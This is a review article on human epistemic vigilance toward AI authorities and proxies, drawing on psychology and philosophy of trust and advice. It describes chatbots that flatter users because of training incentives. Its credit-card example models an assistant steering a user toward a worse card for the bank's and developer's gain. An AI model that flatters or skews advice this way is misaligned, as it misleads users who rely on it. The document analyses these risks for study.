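# Human epistemic vigilance toward AI authorities and proxies

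## How people guard against being misled by other people

Epistemic vigilance is the set of checks that people apply to what others tell them before they accept it. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six co-authors, whose paper *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) argued that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, whether accidental or deliberate. Psychologists developed the idea to explain dealings between humans. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people ask AI systems about health, money and schoolwork, and firms and individuals let these systems talk and bargain on their behalf. Researchers disagree about whether the checks still protect people in these settings, largely because they disagree about what the checks consist of and how well they work between humans.

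The argument for vigilance starts from the different aims of listeners and speakers. A listener wants true and relevant information. A speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and does best by choosing whatever message produces it, true or false. The aims coincide when parents teach their own children, but people also talk to sellers, rivals and strangers. If listeners accepted everything, every lie would work, so speakers with something to gain would lie more. Messages would become less informative, and listeners who kept losing by believing them would stop paying attention. Speakers would then have no reason to go on talking. Since people do talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners sort messages well enough for both sides to gain on average. This indirect argument shows that something must keep most speech honest, but not how much is due to listeners' judgment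 and how much to the penalties for lying.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a lot of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, and they can do so safely because each pays a little attention to where the others are heading, mostly without noticing.

### The checks

One example can illustrate all of them. A neighbour tells Maria that he has researched credit cards, that a new one called DoubleCash is the best, and that she should sign up through a link he will send her.

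In the source check, Maria judges a message by who sends it. A reliable speaker is competent, meaning he has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning he intends to share it. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. She may trust her neighbour about roses but not about interest rates. Judging speakers topic by topic takes effort, so people often rely on a quick general impression instead. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This agreement does not show that the impressions were accurate. People are poor at detecting dishonesty from a speaker's manner, even after training, and even when the liars are three years old. Maria has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the neighbour knows anything about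 banking and how his earlier tips turned out.

In the content check, listeners judge whether the message is coherent and fits what they already know. Say the neighbour adds that the card pays back 10% on every purchase and charges no fee. To understand him, Maria has to recall some of what she knows about cards, including that her own bank pays 1%. Sperber and colleagues think the check takes little effort because she notices the conflict in the course of understanding him. If she thinks little of him, she rejects the claim. If he works in banking and she was only guessing, she corrects her own view. If she trusts him and is also sure of her own view, she has to give up one or the other, which usually takes conscious thought. He can spare her that choice by showing her the card's terms, because she can then accept the claim without relying on his word. Someone who knows nothing about credit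 cards wouldn't notice a conflict, because they have no knowledge of cards to compare the claim with.

Then Maria learns that the bank pays a referral bonus for every customer who uses the link. Motivational vigilance is the part of the source check that deals with what the sender stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, divide it into attention to the speaker's intentions (whether he wants to help the listener or use her) and attention to his incentives (whether he would profit from deceiving her).

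How an ideal listener would combine the two is a question with a mathematical answer. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, start from a speaker who weighs the listener's reward from an action, L, against his own, S:

J = λL + (1 − λ)S

J is the joint reward, and λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker tends to recommend the option with the highest J. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer from the recommendation how good the option probably is for her. Suppose, for illustration, that the better card is worth 1 to Maria and the worse card 0, and that the bonus on DoubleCash is worth 1 to the speaker. If DoubleCash is the worse card, a stranger with λ = 0.2 still gets 0.8 from recommending it and only 0.2 from recommending the other card. He will recommend DoubleCash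 whichever card is better, so Maria learns nothing from his recommendation. In the same situation, a husband with λ = 0.8 would get only 0.2 from recommending DoubleCash and 0.8 from recommending the other card. He would therefore recommend the other card if it were better, so his recommendation of DoubleCash is still good evidence for it. Without the bonus, even the stranger does best by recommending the better card.

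Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 adults in the United States, who read about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit-card case, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses made people think less of the card, but the drop was smaller when they thought the adviser cared about them. Averaged over participants, the judgements in the 16 conditions correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or more in all three scenarios. However, a simpler rule, perceived benevolence minus incentive, explained the data about equally well. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which adviser and listener gained together. In the credit-card case, they split the bonus equally. Larger bonuses then raised people's confidence in the advice, as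 the model predicts. The simpler rule predicted the opposite, and its correlation with people's judgements in the credit-card case was −0.59. People evidently do more than discount advice from anyone who earns money by giving it. But the experimenters helped them by stating every bonus outright and explaining the shared interest twice, and excluded 83 participants who still did not understand it.

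Outside the laboratory Maria may never hear of the bonus, and has to guess at the motive from what the neighbour says. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model a listener who infers the facts, w, and the speaker's bias, β, together from an utterance u:

P(w, β | u) ∝ P(u | w, β) · P(w)

A vigilant listener considers which combinations of facts and bias would have led the speaker to make a claim. If a seller praises only a card's design, a likely explanation is that he wants the sale and has nothing better to offer. Speakers can anticipate this reasoning and choose evidence that makes them look unbiased. They can also mislead without saying anything false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients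 improved but omits that most did not.

Evidence on how well people cope with those who may mislead them is mixed. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of players answer the same questions in turn. The second player saw either the first player's advice or, by "spying", the first player's real answer. Competition made dishonest advice more common and less influential, as vigilance would predict. But advice had only slightly less influence than spied answers. According to figures given by Wu and colleagues, people moved 0.34 of the way towards advice and 0.37 of the way towards a spied answer. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, asked learners to guess the size and position of a rectangle using clues from informants with different intentions. They found limits in how people reason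 when the clues are random or deliberately misleading.

### What keeps speakers honest

Maria's neighbour also has reasons to tell the truth. By asserting that the card is the best, he commits himself to that claim, and she can hold him accountable if the card turns out badly. This accountability depends on her knowing who made the claim and where to find him. Reputation makes the consequences last longer. If misleading her earns him $100 and she has an even chance of finding out, the lie is no longer worthwhile once losing her goodwill, and that of everyone she tells, would cost him more than $200.

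Gossip lets people learn from one another's bad experiences with a neighbour, though they have to check the gossip too, since gossips may be mistaken or have scores to settle. People also punish those who mislead them, with penalties ranging from disbelief to legal sanctions. Disbelief, the simplest penalty, is older than humans. Sperber and colleagues note that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on an individual's alarm calls after it has raised a series of false alarms. Among humans, a social norm supports the penalty. People expect one another not to lie to a neighbour for money, and they back that expectation with approval or disapproval. Institutions make some of these checks and penalties formal. Medical schools certify competence, the authorities penalise those who falsely claim a certificate, courts cross-examine witnesses, and scientific journals send papers out for review.

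These supports work best in small groups, where many people have dealt with the person in question. In larger groups, Sperber and colleagues concede, people often accept a reputation merely because others do, and it can grow far beyond what anyone's direct experience would justify. When a guru with such a reputation says something that clashes with what followers know, they assume it has a deeper meaning rather than doubt it, and they leave the interpretation to the guru. On this account, listeners are least vigilant towards authorities whose standing they cannot test.

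### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, another of the 2010 co-authors, has taken the optimistic reading furthest. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) uses experimental evidence to challenge a tradition, running from ancient Greece to Marxism, that portrays people as gullible. Mercier argues that humans depend so much on communication that they would have fared badly in evolution if anyone could exploit them. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) adds that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers fail. He uses the term "open vigilance" because the same checks that stop bad messages also let people accept surprising ones when the arguments or the source are good enough. He contrasts humans with other great apes, which distrust one another heavily and communicate little, according to the summary in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation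 are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024).

According to the communication scholar Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it does not occur to them to doubt it. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that this default is beneficial because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not function without it. However, it also leads people to believe liars who do not arouse suspicion. In Levine's first experiment on deception, with Steven McCornack in 1990, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief. In decades of similar work, people judging by a speaker's behaviour distinguished lies from truths with 54% accuracy, according to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, and caught fewer than half of the lies.

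Levine and Sperber and colleagues agree that most speech is honest, that people normally believe what they are told, and that a speaker's manner is a poor guide to honesty. *In Trust We Trust* reconciles other differences between them by proposing that people trust freely when little depends on it, and look harder when much does or when the speaker may have an interest in deceiving them. The main remaining disagreement is over what happens before suspicion arises. Levine holds that nothing needs to happen. Sperber and colleagues ask how people could then recognise when to be suspicious, and propose that a low level of monitoring constantly accompanies comprehension.

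Daniel Gilbert's group showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they believed a statement first and needed a further step to doubt it. But it didn't matter to anyone whether these statements were true. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Reading-time studies also count against automatic acceptance. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites findings that readers slow down at claims that contradict their knowledge, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction.

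This evidence shows that people keep checking whether a claim is plausible, but it hardly addresses whether they keep checking that the speaker is honest, where Levine's evidence is stronger. One result does address honesty. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* reports that, in a game with conflicting interests, players with weak evidence rejected honest and cooperative suggestions on 13% of trials and did worse as a result. The paper treats this as evidence for vigilance and against the truth default, although Levine could answer that a conflict of interest is exactly what triggers suspicion.

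If Levine is right, a deceiver only needs to avoid arousing suspicion, whereas Mercier's theory implies that the deceiver must also give convincing reasons for any message that contradicts what the listener believes. Under both theories, people are poorly guarded against a false claim that fits what they know and comes from someone with no visible motive to deceive.

### Sensitivity and criterion

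Disputes about gullibility easily run together how readily people believe and how well they choose what to believe. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, keeps these apart, and Kubsch applies it to vigilance. Let H be the share of true claims that a listener accepts and F the share of false claims that she accepts. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

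c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the listener tells true messages from false ones, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how readily she accepts messages, whether true or false. It is negative if she leans towards belief and positive if she leans towards doubt.

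A trusting listener who accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones has z values of 0.84 and −0.52, which gives d' ≈ 1.37 and c ≈ −0.16. A suspicious listener who accepts 60% of true claims and 13% of false ones has z values of 0.25 and −1.13, which gives d' ≈ 1.38 and c ≈ 0.44. The suspicious listener accepts fewer than half as many falsehoods, but he does so by rejecting more true claims as well, and he is no better at telling the two apart. Whether he is better off depends on how much of what he hears is true.

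| | d' | c | Correct when 90% of claims are true | Correct when 10% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting listener | 1.37 | −0.16 | 79% | 71% |
| Suspicious listener | 1.38 | 0.44 | 63% | 84% |

Levine defends the truth default on the grounds that when most people are honest, a lenient criterion for believing them produces more correct beliefs. In lie-detection studies, people perform poorly because they have low sensitivity to the difference between truths and lies. For example, if they believe 60% of truths and 52% of lies, which is consistent with the 54% average accuracy, their sensitivity (d') is about 0.2.

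Making people more suspicious does not necessarily make them more discerning, and may make them less so. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend their finding that people judged both truths and lies less accurately after being made distrustful in an experiment, partly because they relied on false ideas about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, doubts this explanation because most such cues are uninformative, so relying on them should not push accuracy below chance. He does expect careful thought to help when a message's content offers useful clues. An experiment with logical arguments fits that expectation. In *Beware of vested interests*, Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez attributed the same kinds of inference to a respected citizen or a corrupt politician. People were better at rejecting invalid conclusions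 from the politician and showed no significant difference on valid ones, which means they were better at telling the two apart.

The social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, whose work Harkness (2020) recounts, found that the participants who thought best of other people were also the best at working out whom to trust. This may be because people who trust more often also learn more often whether their trust was justified. The setting matters too, and the same public can lean towards belief in conversation but towards doubt online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information online more often than they accepted false information.

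### AI authorities, AI proxies and manipulation

A speaker who makes an assertion claims enough knowledge for others to believe it, and one who makes a request claims enough standing for others to comply. AI systems now do both. An AI authority is a system that people present or treat as having expertise, rank or the right to direct others. For example, a chatbot is an AI authority when a user asks it whether a diet works and treats its answer as a dietitian's. An AI proxy is a system that speaks, negotiates or decides for a person or an organisation, such as an agent that haggles with a car dealer on a buyer's behalf. Motivational vigilance towards a proxy has to extend to whoever deployed it. One system can be both an authority and a proxy. When her bank's assistant recommends DoubleCash, Maria may take the assistant for a financial expert although it speaks for the bank.

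Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or subverting their reasoning. A neighbour who shows Maria the card's terms and mentions his bonus is persuading her, even if he badly wants the money. If he invents a deadline so that she signs before comparing offers, he is manipulating her. Manipulation does not require falsehood, as the example of the investigator with the selectively reported patients shows. An honest mistake is not manipulation, though it may harm her just as much.

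Some AI systems are openly declared as AI by their operators, while others pose as humans. Maria can judge a declared AI by whatever she believes about such systems, rightly or wrongly. If an AI passes for her neighbour, she relies on his track record, his goodwill and his fear of losing face, none of which applies to the AI. Even a declaration tells her only what kind of speaker she is dealing with. For example, the bank can label its assistant as software without disclosing the commission the bank earns on each card.

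## Why these defences might work, or fail, against AI

Researchers disagree about how Maria will respond if the bank's assistant gives her the same advice her neighbour did. Some expect her to judge it much as she would if it came from anyone else. Others think the assistant's polished manner will keep her from doubting the advice. Others expect her to treat the assistant as a person out of habit, or to fall back on a stereotype about machines. She could do several of these at once, but each account predicts different experimental results.

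### Judging what is said, whoever says it

Hugo Mercier draws an optimistic conclusion from vigilance theory. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he did not think people should worry about AI making public debate worse, though he added that he knew little about language models. He argues that people reject claims that are too implausible, even when they know nothing about the speaker. When a claim is plausible, they consider who vouches for it, such as a newspaper whose reputation would suffer if the story were false. AI makes it easier to write a false article but does not supply a reputable publisher. Mercier also expects that if people noticed they were easy to trick, they would change their minds less, which in signal detection terms means adopting a stricter criterion.

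Mercier also argues that propagandists struggle to find readers, not to produce articles. This applies less to chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention. He accepted that AI might gain some persuasive power by fitting arguments to each listener, but could not see how anyone would do this on a large scale. Chatbots now do it in every conversation. His case for not worrying about chatbots therefore depends mainly on the content check.

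Some evidence suggests that much of AI's persuasiveness comes from the content of its arguments. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which AI arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised the source as AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) attributes these systems' persuasiveness to the large amounts of relevant evidence they present. As its title indicates, they can also persuade people of falsehoods, so responding to evidence protects people only to the extent that they can tell whether it is sound.

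In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) goes through the checks that people use on unfamiliar websites. He finds that checking the content of a chatbot's answer can expose an implausible claim but is less help with a plausible one. When he asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it replied that the name referred to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong because two of the names don't match. A plausible answer is harder to assess. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, the assertion counts as some evidence, because people usually make clear when they are guessing. Magnus argues that a chatbot's tone doesn't show when its answer is a guess.

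Testing a chatbot on familiar questions first doesn't help much either. A human expert who answers such questions well probably knows more than the listener, since it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended at exactly the same point. But ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and then go badly wrong about a related thesis. Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer systems make fewer such mistakes, but users still can't tell from a lower error rate which answers are wrong.

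### When a trustworthy manner costs nothing

When listeners cannot judge a claim by its content, they rely on the speaker's manner instead. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that this reliance lets conversational AI get past their defences, even when nobody intends to deceive. The argument has five steps.

1. People monitor messages for reasons to doubt, and provisionally accept a message if they find none.
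2. Some qualities of human speakers are informative because they are costly. It usually takes organised knowledge to speak fluently about a difficult subject, and it takes effort to attend closely to another person's problem.
3. A language model produces fluent, attentive answers at almost no cost, and they are just as fluent when they are false.
4. People discount an advertiser's boasts because they know that boasting is cheap and can see what the advertiser wants. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, and there is no obvious motive behind it.
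5. People therefore find no reason to doubt the answer, and accept it by default.

Maynard calls an AI's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not indicate the knowledge and goodwill they would in a person. Unlike the soldiers hidden in the Trojan horse, these qualities are visible, and they themselves cause people to lower their guard.

Users can also hand over the checking by asking a chatbot whether an argument is good or a source reliable. But training can encourage chatbots to flatter. Developers adjust models to produce answers that human raters prefer, and Sharma and colleagues, whom Maynard cites, found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. People may notice a human flatterer's ulterior motive, but a model that flatters because of its training has no such motive to notice. Users may even mistake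 agreement for impartiality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), some participants praised the AI's advice as objective or free from bias.

The hypothesis implies that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, though Maynard labels this a speculation. They use AI more, so they have more chances to be influenced. They may check less because they are confident they would notice problems. They may also watch for the wrong problem, like a programmer who catches every invented function name but does not notice how the AI has framed the task. They may also be better at finding reasons for the AI's conclusions. Maynard borrows this last point from research by Kahan and colleagues, who found that people with better numerical skills were more politically polarised because they used those skills to defend their own side. Yet Maynard also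 expects expertise to protect people within their own field. The two predictions are compatible only if the danger lies outside that field, or in influences that expertise does not help to detect. An experiment would therefore need to measure expertise and general sophistication separately.

Maynard cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants, as evidence that something unusual is happening, because AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. But better evidence would also be more persuasive to people who checked every claim carefully, so this result does not show whether vigilance failed or worked. As a more direct test, Maynard proposes adding hedges and hesitations to AI answers and seeing whether people believe them less. He expects the effect to weaken when people have been warned, face an important decision, compare several sources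 or have repeatedly seen the system make mistakes. People learned to distrust advertising, and they may learn to distrust fluent AI too, provided they find out when it has misled them.

Kubsch agrees that a confident manner is no longer a sign of reliability. But while Maynard argues that doubt does not arise, Kubsch argues that readers still automatically compare every message with what they know, and that a confident manner can override the doubt this comparison raises. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI text may get past readers' checks of both source and content.

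Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of its energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. If the AI answers that each bounce simply uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject this at once. An answer that cites the work-energy theorem and blames gravity is harder to reject. It is also wrong, since gravity gives back on the way down all the energy it takes on the way up. The student may sense that the answer does not fit but accept it anyway because the terminology is impressive. If Kubsch is right that readers feel this doubt, we would expect them to slow down at such a claim even when they go on to accept it, rather than read on at their normal speed as they would without any doubt.

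Kubsch also makes this argument in reply to Mercier. Confidence is informative between humans because a speaker who is confidently wrong loses reputation. A model trained to produce what readers like still sounds confident but does not face that penalty. People's checks work as well as they ever did, but the cues they rely on are not informative in the same way when they come from a model. Evidence that people are hard to fool in human conversation therefore does not carry over to AI.

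Readers have little information for judging the source of a chatbot's answer. The answer draws on more sources than the chatbot can name, and no speaker has staked a reputation on it. Some systems add citations, but a made-up reference looks just like a real one. According to Kubsch, readers therefore imagine a speaker, based on the answer's tone and their own ideas about science. A reader who thinks of science as certain and technical imagines an expert whom nobody should question, while one whose community has been harmed by science may imagine a speaker who deserves suspicion. The imagined speaker shifts each reader's criterion for accepting the claim, even though neither has examined it. Kubsch expects well-calibrated readers to take a claim they cannot assess to someone who can, or to leave the question open.

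### Treating machines like people

The idea that readers imagine a speaker behind the text draws on an older theory called "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people unthinkingly applied social rules to computers. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and favoured those on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. Reeves and Nass argued that the human brain evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so it reacts automatically to anything that does.

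In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants who then evaluated it on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave 4.5, as if people were being polite to the first computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a replication with 132 participants, in which the average was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed that the two computers were connected, and so been polite to both. The original comparison involved only 20 people, so it may have exaggerated the effect.

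*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will still hold for chatbots, because they are new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. But it matters whether people believe they are talking to a machine. When Schechtman and colleagues had participants converse with a program that gave scripted replies, those who thought a person was replying did much more to build a relationship. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI outperformed humans at creating closeness only when participants thought it was human. If people's social responses were fully automatic, they would not depend on whether the partner was labelled as human or AI. These findings are still compatible with a weaker version of the theory, which *High- versus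 low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* proposes, in which disclosure leaves the social cues in place but may change how people interpret them.

Even if people are reliably polite to computers, that would not show that they believe what computers tell them. For the theory to apply to vigilance, people must also give a friendly machine the same benefit of the doubt as a friendly person, or feel awkward about challenging it. If they do, a name and a warm tone should make them more likely to accept both true and false claims, and telling them that the source is an AI should make little difference.

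### Treating machines like machines

People may also respond to an AI as a machine rather than as a person, judging it by what they think machines in general are like. This rule of thumb is called the machine heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly someone holds it. The paper also identifies six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

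The heuristic can raise or lower trust, since some of these labels are flattering and others are not. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive version (machines are more accurate than humans) from a negative one (machines cannot make nuanced judgements), and ask what kind of person applies each. The task also matters. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people may prefer algorithms for analysis and prediction but resist letting them make moral decisions, because they think machines lack empathy and moral understanding.

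The belief that machines are neutral poses the greatest risk to motivational vigilance. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites findings that people regard algorithmic decisions as less driven by self-interest or bad intentions than human ones. Chatbots can strengthen this impression by sounding like an encyclopaedia, frequently mentioning "studies" and having no visible race, gender or class. Maria discounted her neighbour's advice once she knew about his bonus, but if she assumes that the assistant is neutral, she may never ask who earns a commission when she follows its advice.

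This account predicts that people will accept a calculation more readily, and a moral judgement less readily, if they think a machine made it, even when the words are identical. The effect should be strongest in people who score high on the scale. But because people apply the stereotype before considering a message's content, it should change their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

### Whose interests to check

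An assistant may have no interests of its own, but the people behind it do. The developer wants customers to keep using its model, the bank wants to sell cards, and Maria wants a good card but may also want to hear that her first choice was right. The model of a self-interested adviser from Oktar and colleagues' experiments can accommodate this with one more term:

J = 0.45L + 0.30B + 0.25D

Here L is the reward to Maria, B the reward to the bank and D the reward to the developer, and the weights are illustrative. Suppose that DoubleCash is the worse card for her, that the bank gains 1 if she takes it, and that the developer gains 1 whenever the assistant agrees with her. If she says she is leaning towards DoubleCash, recommending it scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, against 0.45 for the better card. If she keeps her preference to herself, DoubleCash scores only 0.30, so the assistant recommends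 the better card. Her interests carry the most weight of the three, but the bank's and the developer's together can outweigh them. The bank's instructions and the developer's training could produce the same tendency without the assistant calculating any such sum.

A source check on an AI could therefore include asking who built it, who deployed it, what each earns from the advice, and what the user has revealed about the answer she hopes for. Maria can't shame the assistant, but she can complain about the bank or leave it, the kind of accountability Mercier has in mind. Competence is harder to check. Magnus points out that companies keep changing their models, and that accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, so a good record may not apply to the next answer. Reputation can mislead, too. Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*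 that AI answers gain credibility from appearing inside tools that people already trust, such as search engines and email programs. But delivering email reliably doesn't show that a company's AI gives good medical advice.

### Trust, reliance and authority

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has put an AI through such checks can then trust it or only rely on it, meaning act on the expectation that it will work. Maria relies on her alarm clock, but she would have no cause to feel betrayed if it failed. *Caveat Usor* contrasts "trust enthusiasts", who want developers to make AI trustworthy so that people can trust it, with "trust sceptics", who regard trust as a relationship between persons and say that AI allows only reliance. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers largely agree that scientists must be able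 to trust the colleagues whose work they depend on, and that only someone who can be held accountable can be trusted. That theory does not cover scientists' dependence on an AI system whose workings nobody can see. Magnus sides with the sceptics, on the grounds that testimony requires knowledge and sincerity, and that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense.

*Caveat Usor* takes a middle position, arguing that people can trust an object, in the sense that they stop questioning whether it does its job, and still be vigilant, in the sense that they are ready to question it again if it shows signs of malfunction. This vigilance resembles the relaxed attention of pedestrians that Sperber and colleagues describe. It protects people only if malfunctions produce signs that they notice, which Maynard and Kubsch doubt.

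A related dispute is whether an AI can be an epistemic authority, meaning a source that knows so much more about a subject than a person does that the person has reason to defer to it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some systems qualify if authority depends on reliability rather than on having beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this view, denying that high accuracy gives a system genuine expertise or obliges people to follow it.

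If Lange is right, should people replace their own judgement with the system's? The argument for doing so appeals to the system's track record. If the system is right on 90% of a series of yes-or-no questions and Maria on 70%, with independent errors, they are both right on 63% of the questions and disagree on 34%. She is right 90% of the time if she always follows the system, but only 80% if she follows her own view in a random half of their disagreements. Overruling the system improves her accuracy only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right.

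Lange thinks people should treat an AI system's answer as strong evidence alongside their own, and defer to it unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they know something relevant that the system probably did not consider. He objects to complete deference partly because AI shows none of the hesitation that reveals a human expert's limits, and because a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. The second objection applies better to a system that outputs only a diagnosis than to a chatbot, which can offer reasons for the doctor to check.

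### Telling the accounts apart

Many people treat AI as an authority whatever philosophers conclude, so researchers need experiments to find out how well people choose when to defer to it. They can attribute the same message to either an AI or a person, which tests for stereotypes about machines. They can also keep the attribution fixed and vary how fluent or friendly the message is, which tests whether manner sways people. To measure how well people tell true messages from false ones, they need to include both.

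| Account | Sensitivity | Criterion | AI compared with a human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content checks carry over | Depends on the listener's knowledge, as with human speakers | Unchanged, or stricter once people know they can be tricked | Little difference when the arguments are the same |
| A trustworthy manner costs nothing | Lower, because true and false answers are equally fluent | More lenient, unless warnings or visible errors arouse doubt | People accept AI more readily, but less so if its answers are hesitant |
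| Computers are social actors | No better than with a person of the same manner | More lenient towards a warm or polite system | Little difference, even when people know the source is an AI |
| Machine heuristic | Unchanged, because the stereotype ignores content | More lenient for calculations, stricter for moral judgements | Depends on the task, even when the wording is the same |

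## Experiments comparing advice from AI and from people

Psychologists worked out how to measure the influence of advice long before chatbots existed. In the judge-adviser method, a participant (the judge) first answers a question alone, then sees an adviser's answer, and may revise before giving a final one. Researchers often pay for good answers, so that careless ones cost the judge money. To compare AI with people, they vary who gives the advice. The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

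weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Maria guesses that a new card would earn her $100 a year, the bank's assistant tells her $160, and she settles on $130. The weight she gave its advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the assistant and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

The weight can exceed 1. If the assistant had said $102 and Maria had moved to $105, it would be 2.5, so researchers usually cap or drop such cases. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the judges ignored it and the other half copied it. Maria also has to give an estimate before she hears the advice. Outside the laboratory she would often ask the chatbot first, without making her own estimate, so these experiments may understate its influence.

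### Aversion and appreciation

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation.

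The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments measured different things. The first set tested whether participants wanted to use an algorithm, by having them choose whose forecasts to use after they had seen it make mistakes. The second tested how much an algorithm's advice changed participants' estimates, and those participants mostly had no record of mistakes to go on.

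In a later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI sources. People who had to decide whether to accept the advice preferred it from humans, though less so when the decision had little to do with them personally. Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols, in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed how the public received seven real AI deployments. They argue that people mostly objected to a lack of transparency, consent and influence over the process, and seldom to the technology itself. People can object on these grounds without thinking the system's answers are wrong.

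### Investment advice

In three experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, most participants said they would rather have a human adviser, but in all three, AI advice influenced them about as much as human advice did. Antipov (2026) describes the experiments, which had more than 1,250 participants and were published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants could win or lose real money. After saying which kind of adviser they wanted, they looked at the investment options, made a provisional decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they invested. In one experiment, which also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

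*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier conference poster, reports two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 participants who each played 32 or 26 rounds. On a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), the average in the first experiment was 56.78, only slightly on the human side. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between the two sources. But people with strong preferences took more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. Equal averages can therefore hide individuals who lean in opposite directions, and perhaps only a strong dislike of AI makes people somewhat resistant to its advice.

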